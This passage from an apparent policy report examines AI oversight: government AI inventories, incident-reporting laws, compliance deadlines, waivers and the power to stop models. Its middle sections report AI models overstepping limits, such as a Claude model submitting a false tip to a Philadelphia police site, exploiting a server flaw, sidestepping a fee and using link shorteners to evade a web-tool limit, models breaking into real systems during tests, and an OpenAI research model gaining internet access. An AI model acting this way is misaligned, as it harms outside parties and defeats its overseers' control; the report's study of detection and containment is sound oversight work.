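The 2025 American inventory provides very little of this information. Its question about appeals applied only to high-impact systems in use, which made up about 227 of the 3,611 entries (6%), judging by the percentages that Das and colleagues report. The question was whether an appeal process existed, so even a complete answer would not show how many people had appealed or won. Das and colleagues also cite a comparison of AI registers in 72 countries, which found that the registers rarely include questions about appeals.

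Some agencies already appear to have useful evidence. Das and colleagues quote an entry that describes sending errors to a "manual resolution queue" for trained staff. An overseer would learn more from the length of that queue and how often staff overturn the software's result than from a "yes" to the question about appeals. Agencies could publish both figures each year without revealing anything about individuals.

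A frontier provider is further from the people affected than a government agency is. Its chat window may let users mark an answer as bad, but in a benefits office the user is the caseworker, so the claimant has no way to do this. A caseworker who trusts a wrong summary has no reason to mark it. The office therefore has to tell claimants about the assistant, collect their objections and pass on to the provider those that suggest a fault in the model.

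### What companies must report, and to whom

Lawmakers have given frontier providers a different duty, which is to report serious incidents. The three main sets of rules compare as follows:

| Rules | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days after the provider learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None required |
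| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
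| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by that office |

The European definition is by far the broadest of the three. It is the only one that might require a provider to report that its model had led caseworkers to unlawfully reject disabled people's claims.

Under the Code, providers should also look for incidents beyond their own systems, for example in news coverage and research, and make it easy for customers and users to report them. California's emergency office must accept reports from the public too. Claimants can't report an incident, however, if they don't know that a model was involved.

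None of these rules has yet produced a public record comparable to the government inventories. California's first summary is due in 2027, New York's law is not in force, and the European reports are confidential. For now, the public depends mostly on what companies choose to disclose.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic made such a disclosure on 9 October 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified each of them and briefed the White House. It called the real-world impact minimal.

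The best-known case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days after the submission.

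The spam filter prevented the harm and hid the incident from the people who ran the site, so nobody in Philadelphia had a reason to complain. Only Anthropic had the transcript that showed what had happened. This is the reverse of the Dutch pattern, in which the agency had the evidence but outsiders had to find the problem.

The tip would almost certainly not have counted as a reportable incident under any of the three sets of rules. A legal deadline would also have done little for the Philadelphia police, since companies must report to a central office and generally don't have to tell whoever was affected. Anthropic told them anyway, but only after more than two months, a delay the police called unacceptable.

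Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic investigated itself and did not publish how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of test runs were affected. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the workarounds occurred once in a thousand runs or once in a million. Rijo also notes that the operator of one link-shortening service had contacted Anthropic, so at least one outsider noticed something.

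Anthropic had been more precise about some graver incidents a month before. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed the fourth, from January, because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered that set in August, while preparing material for METR.

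The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The milder cases in the October disclosure were found mostly because Anthropic had broadened its review to include less severe behaviour.

The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. A legal deadline that starts when a provider discovers an incident would not have shortened that time, and a provider that searches less carefully has fewer deadlines to meet. Regulators could reduce this problem by also requiring providers to search a sample of their records at fixed intervals and publish the sample size along with the number of incidents found.

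Outside testers found other incidents. In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a report on its security tests of Claude Mythos 5, for which it had disabled the usual safeguards and given the model internet access. In nine of 43 test runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A government tester can publish bad news even if the company would prefer it didn't, and its count includes the runs in which nothing went wrong.

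All these incidents happened in tests or internal use, where a company can search logs more freely than customers' conversations. Anthropic's disclosures are therefore good evidence that a company can find misbehaviour in its own logs, but weak evidence that it would find harm to people who don't appear in those logs.

### When each office sees only one complaint

A frontier model can harm many people without any one office seeing enough cases to notice. Suppose 200 benefits offices use assistants built on the same model, each office decides 4,000 claims a year, and a fault in the model causes one wrongful refusal in every 2,000 claims. That makes 400 wrongful refusals a year across all the offices. If one in ten of those claimants appeals and wins, about 40 appeals will succeed. More than 160 offices will probably see none, and only three or four will see more than one.

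Investigators need to know why appeals succeeded, as well as how many did. If claimants normally win 2,000 appeals a year for various reasons, another 40 will be lost in normal yearly variation. But if each office records why it reversed a decision, and "misread medical evidence" normally accounts for 50 of those reversals, a rise to 90 would be very hard to attribute to chance. If the offices also record the model version, investigators can see whether the extra cases began with an update.

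A ministry or statistics office could collect these counts every month and ask the provider to investigate when one category jumps. Offices would first need to agree on the categories, and staff would sometimes choose the wrong one, but this would still take much less work than having reporters telephone 32 lawyers.

Providers should report grave incidents individually, within days, and deployers should send regular counts of smaller errors, broken down by model version and type of decision. Lowering the legal threshold so that every wrongful refusal counted as a serious incident would be a poor alternative, because the AI Office would receive thousands of separate reports about misread letters and could overlook one about an attack on a power grid.

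## Deadlines, waivers and the power to stop a system

Evidence that a system harms people, or that an agency has skipped its safeguards, is of little use unless somebody can stop the system. In the United States, OMB leaves it to the agency running a system to stop it.

### Comply or stop by 3 April 2026

Vought's memorandum gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that every high-impact use had the minimum safeguards. An agency had to "safely discontinue" any use that lacked them. This requirement applied only to the AI functionality, so a department could keep its case-management software and turn off the part that scored the cases. OMB could ask to see the records, but the memorandum set no penalty for missing the deadline.

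The April 2026 deadline was the second of its kind. According to Just Security, the Biden administration's memorandum required agencies to stop using non-compliant systems from December 2024, though Biometric Update reported that agencies could request extensions. The 2025 rules kept many of the same safeguards, so by April 2026 agencies had had two years to prepare.

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared the answers with the updated inventories:

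| Agency | What it told reporters | What its updated inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | It had met every requirement and had paused or ended any use that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Its one high-impact use had proper safeguards | Monitoring procedures unfinished, independent review not completed |
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Safeguard answers for 90 deployed uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
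| State | It had decommissioned nothing | One high-impact pilot retired; no information on appeals for the other two uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | It was still confirming the status of its uses | A records-management tool relabelled "not high-impact"; another use still missing safeguards |
| Energy | No reply | Two uses relabelled "not high-impact" |

Veterans Affairs did by far the most paperwork. Its 90 completed and four withdrawn entries are probably the same 94 for which it had left the potential impacts question blank in OMB's file.

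The Department of Energy's two uses were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Staff can use Copilot for almost anything, so either label might have been right, but the new label removed the laboratory's duty to find out which one was.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no update and did not reply. Health and Human Services had reported more active uses than any other agency, according to GovExec.

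### What the late departments did next

FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 high-impact uses among the Department of Homeland Security's active systems in January. Another 46 were on OMB's list, but the department had decided they were not high-impact. One of the 51 was Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration agents compare someone's face or fingerprints with government records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used it since May 2025 but still had no finished impact assessment, no fail-safe and no way for people to appeal.

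The department published its update in July, more than three months late. The update listed most of the missing safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Either those safeguards existed in April and the department had not recorded them, or it had kept using systems it should have stopped. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions before the article was published.

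Some of the other changes were harder to defend:

- ICE moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to the pilot stage, although it had been operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted the safeguard answers, all of which had read "in progress".
- Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from a mobile identity tool for travellers. It gave no reason and erased the safeguard answers it had already supplied.
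- ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025. The January list had described it as not yet deployed.

The department also moved one system, a Transportation Security Administration screening tool called Answer Engine, to a higher classification. It retired two high-impact ICE tools, Hurricane Score, which dated from 2019, and a résumé screener that was only months old. It is unclear whether the deadline influenced either decision. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) still found that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

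The Justice Department has published less. Before the deadline, MeriTalk reported that the FBI had not completed the impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses, and that other parts of the department were in a similar position. In August, the department still had no updated inventory, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The FBI's public list had 50 uses, but its chief AI officer said that month that the bureau had approved 139. The bureau said the rest would appear in the next annual inventory, so for several months outsiders could not check whether the new high-impact uses had safeguards.

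The clearest evidence about enforcement comes from the IRS, the US tax service. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reported in September that the agency's inspector general had examined the records for five AI uses and found testing documents for only one. Managers said that staff had done the data checks but had not made documenting them a priority. The IRS agreed that by November 2026, seven months after the deadline, it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems it was already using, with no mention of switching any of them off in the meantime.

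### Waivers, pilots and new labels

An agency that cannot meet a requirement in time can legitimately keep its system running by getting a waiver. Its chief AI officer must decide in writing, after a risk assessment of that system, that meeting the requirement would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must renew it every year. The agency must also publish a summary.

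This test has the same two grounds, in almost the same words, as the Biden administration's 2024 version, as quoted in FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). The wording therefore hardly supports Langevin's view that this test is more permissive.

Very few waivers are publicly known. FedScoop read about 20 agencies' compliance plans in the autumn of 2025. Most described a waiver process, but no agency said it had approved a waiver. After the April deadline, FedScoop found a waiver at the Department of Energy, where the chief AI officer had waived the independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. But the department had labelled the tool "not high-impact", so it probably didn't need a waiver.

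One reason for the shortage is that a new label is much easier to get than a waiver, since a lower-ranking official can approve it and never has to renew it. An agency that asks for a waiver admits that its system is risky and lacks a safeguard, and it then has more work to do than an agency that denies the risk.

OPM has since encouraged agencies to use the lower label. In August 2026, it advised them that AI for evaluating job applicants or checking files before an offer is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic supplies the justification for the decision. OPM's chief information officer said agencies had been "overly cautious".

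A proper review should matter, but an agency that accepts OPM's argument no longer has to monitor the tool, and monitoring is how it would learn whether officials review the recommendations or just approve them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, welcomed the clearer instructions but pointed out that a summary or recommendation about a candidate will probably affect who gets the job.

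The 2025 memorandum also introduced an exemption for pilots. A pilot can go ahead without the minimum safeguards on four conditions:

1. It is limited in scale and duration.
2. The chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency tracks that certification centrally.
3. People can opt in and out, with enough notice, "when possible".
4. The agency applies the safeguards where practicable.

OMB sets no limit on how long a pilot can last or how many people it can affect. ICE's licence-plate tool had been running for months before it became a pilot, and drivers can hardly opt out of having their plates photographed. Amsterdam's four-month trial of Smart Check was a pilot in a much stricter sense. An American pilot could meet the same standard if OMB required an end date, a limit on the number of people affected, and a published test of success.

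Canada's exemption is narrower. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive excludes only systems in test environments, so a department that tried out its software on real claims would probably still have to comply.

### Did the deadline work?

On a favourable reading, the deadline pushed agencies to do work they had put off. Veterans Affairs completed records for 90 systems, Homeland Security filled in most of its blanks, and several high-impact tools went out of use. On this view, these gains outweigh a few questionable labels. On the opposite reading, the deadline rewarded agencies for relabelling their systems or moving them to an earlier stage, since both were quicker than adding safeguards.

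More systems fit the favourable reading. Around the deadline, well over a hundred had newly completed records, while FedScoop identified a handful that agencies had relabelled. But agencies had done much of their relabelling earlier. They knew the deadline was coming, and by the time they submitted their 2025 inventories, they had already taken 44 of the 272 linked systems out of the top category.

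A completed record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the agency writes it. NASA assured reporters that its safeguards were in place while its own inventory listed two as unfinished. The Department of Labor and NASA said they had dropped uses that did not meet the requirements, but neither agency named one in its statement. The deadline therefore seems to have been fairly effective at getting agencies to complete records, but not at getting them to shut systems down.

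OMB could, with little effort, make the next deadline harder to avoid. On the day of the deadline, it could list every system that was classified as high-impact a year earlier and show whether each is now compliant, waived, relabelled or stopped. Agencies could still relabel a system, but the change would be public.

### Canada's sanctions and the Dutch courts

Canadian departments face a more explicit threat. The directive lets the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers behind the policy, respond to non-compliance by taking any measure that it considers appropriate and that the Financial Administration Act allows. The directive also refers to separate lists of consequences for institutions and for individual officials. It does not require the Board to announce sanctions, so the public can't easily tell how serious the threat is.

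The Board's power before launch may matter more. Level IV systems, the riskiest kind, need the Board's approval to operate, and the Board can withhold it without proving that anyone broke a rule. Departments must also have recovery and continuity plans in case higher-risk systems become unavailable. These plans make it easier to stop a system later, because staff already know how they would handle cases without it.

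In the Netherlands, the strongest intervention came from a court. The government's SyRI system combined records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and debts to flag people for possible fraud investigations. A coalition of civil-society groups and a trade union federation sued the state. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because nobody outside could adequately check how the system worked. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI.

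The SyRI claimants had to use the civil courts because, as Verboeket and van den Brink explain, Dutch administrative courts review decisions, and an authority's choice to use an algorithm isn't legally a decision. This turned out to be an advantage, because their case ended the whole system. The student who beat DUO in court won only his own case, and DUO kept using the risk score for years.

The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for its discriminatory use of nationality data in the childcare benefits scandal, and €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The tax administration had stopped using the blacklist two years earlier, so the second fine only punished past conduct. Such fines go to the treasury, so one part of the state was in effect paying another, and public criticism probably hurt the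 tax administration more than the money did.

The court and the regulator relied on privacy law, which let them act against a system whether or not anybody had listed it in the Algorithm Register. The register didn't open until December 2022.

### Powers over frontier companies

The European Commission's powers over frontier providers go further than those of any of these government overseers. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, it can demand documents. If those are not enough, or a systemic risk needs investigating, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

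The European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act date only from August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission must hear the provider's side before it imposes a fine, and the provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. These protections are reasonable, but they make fines a slow response to a fault that is already harming people.

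The American state laws rely on much smaller penalties. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including failure to follow its own published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, for whom a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Such a developer could probably earn that back in a day by releasing a model early. The lawsuit and the publicity might worry it more than the penalty.

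Neither state has a regulator that can order a model off the market, as the Commission can. Both states can punish a developer for hiding a serious incident, but they rely largely on the developer to stop the model that caused it.

### A company stops its own work

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed with stricter controls. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

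An eleven-day pause sets back a company competing with rivals, and OpenAI deserves credit for it. But the pause covered only training and evaluation, so customers could keep using existing models. OpenAI has shown that it can interrupt its own research, which is easier than withdrawing a product that other organisations rely on every day. It also decided for itself when the problem was serious enough to stop and when it was safe to restart.

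The 35 seconds start only when the order is given. Somebody has to notice the problem first, and Anthropic took about seven months to find a break-in by one of its models. A faster switch would barely have shortened that delay.

### An order to remove one model from the government

The US government has also ordered the withdrawal of a model already in use, though for reasons that had little to do with faults in the model. MeriTalk reported that President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies already using its products six months to phase them out. The order followed the company's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

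The same day, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, removed Anthropic from its main purchasing schedule and from USAi.gov, a shared platform for trying out AI models (GSA, 2026). A federal judge in California halted the order on 26 March, and GSA restored access. Because many agencies reached the model through one platform, GSA could turn access off and on again for all of them.

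Elsewhere, the government had to find where Claude was being used before it could stop using it, but the merged inventory did not come out until about six weeks after the order. Most of the inventory's 25 entries on Claude came from the State Department and Health and Human Services. The company's head of public sector told the court that he knew of six agencies that had ended their use and ten more that had contracts or used Claude through third parties, FedScoop reported. Anyone carrying out the order would have needed both the inventory and the company's list, and could still have missed products that used Claude but were sold under other names.

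The order had its most lasting effect at the Pentagon, which is exempt from the inventory. On 6 March the department told its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). More than three weeks after that period ended on 2 September, the Associated Press still described the removal as continuing (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court fight may explain some of the delay.

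The courts have disagreed about whether the removal was lawful. In August the California judge ruled that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record of its reasons "slim". But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under a different law. The majority accepted that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national-security functions. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

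After that decision, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor may well find it easier to stop using a model everywhere than to prove it has removed the model from all its Pentagon work. A restriction aimed at one customer can therefore affect many others if nobody keeps good records of where the model runs.

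The case also illustrates the risk that an official who can order thousands of offices to stop using a model for safety reasons will try to do so for political ones. A regulator with this power should have to publish its evidence, as far as security allows, and defend it quickly before a judge.

### Why a frontier model needs more than one switch

A fraud model usually has one owner. When DUO stopped using its risk score, no other organisation's software stopped working. A frontier model may support thousands of services run by unconnected organisations. If it were stopped, some could switch to another model in an afternoon, while others would have to suspend their services.

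The 200 benefits offices from the previous section together decide 800,000 claims a year, or about 61,500 in four weeks. The fault in their shared model causes one wrongful refusal in every 2,000 claims, or about 31 in four weeks. If each claim takes half an hour longer without the assistant, switching the model off for those four weeks would add nearly 31,000 hours of staff work, and many claimants would wait longer for money they need.

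Suppose the offices keep the assistant but make a caseworker read the medical evidence in full before refusing anyone. If they refuse one claim in five, caseworkers would have to read about 12,300 files, which would take about 6,150 hours. This check would probably catch most of the 31 mistakes with a fifth of the work. If the fault affected one claim in 20 instead, it would cause about 3,000 wrongful refusals in those four weeks, and a complete stop would be much easier to justify.

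Several parties can restrict a model, and each can do something that the others can't:

| Who acts | What they can turn off | Who feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | A version, a feature or a customer's account | All its customers, or only one |
| Host | Access through its servers | Customers of that cloud service |
| Software firm | One function, or the model behind its product | Every office that bought the product |
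| Office | One task | Its own staff and claimants |

A regulator should normally start with the narrowest restriction that removes the danger. It might have the provider turn off web browsing, then block one type of task, then return customers to the previous version, and withdraw the model only if those steps fail. For some dangers, such as a model helping people build a biological weapon, the provider should cut off access first and discuss the details afterwards. Nobody can recall the copies of a model's weights once a developer has published them, so in that case the regulator has to act before release.

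Each step also needs preparation. The provider can restore an earlier version only if it has kept that version running, and the office can change models only if its software allows it. The FBI sensibly designs its AI uses so that it can swap one model for another, partly to keep up with a changing market. A replacement will make different mistakes, so the benefits office should test a second model on its 300 old files before it needs one. It should also keep enough trained caseworkers to decide the most urgent claims without any assistant.
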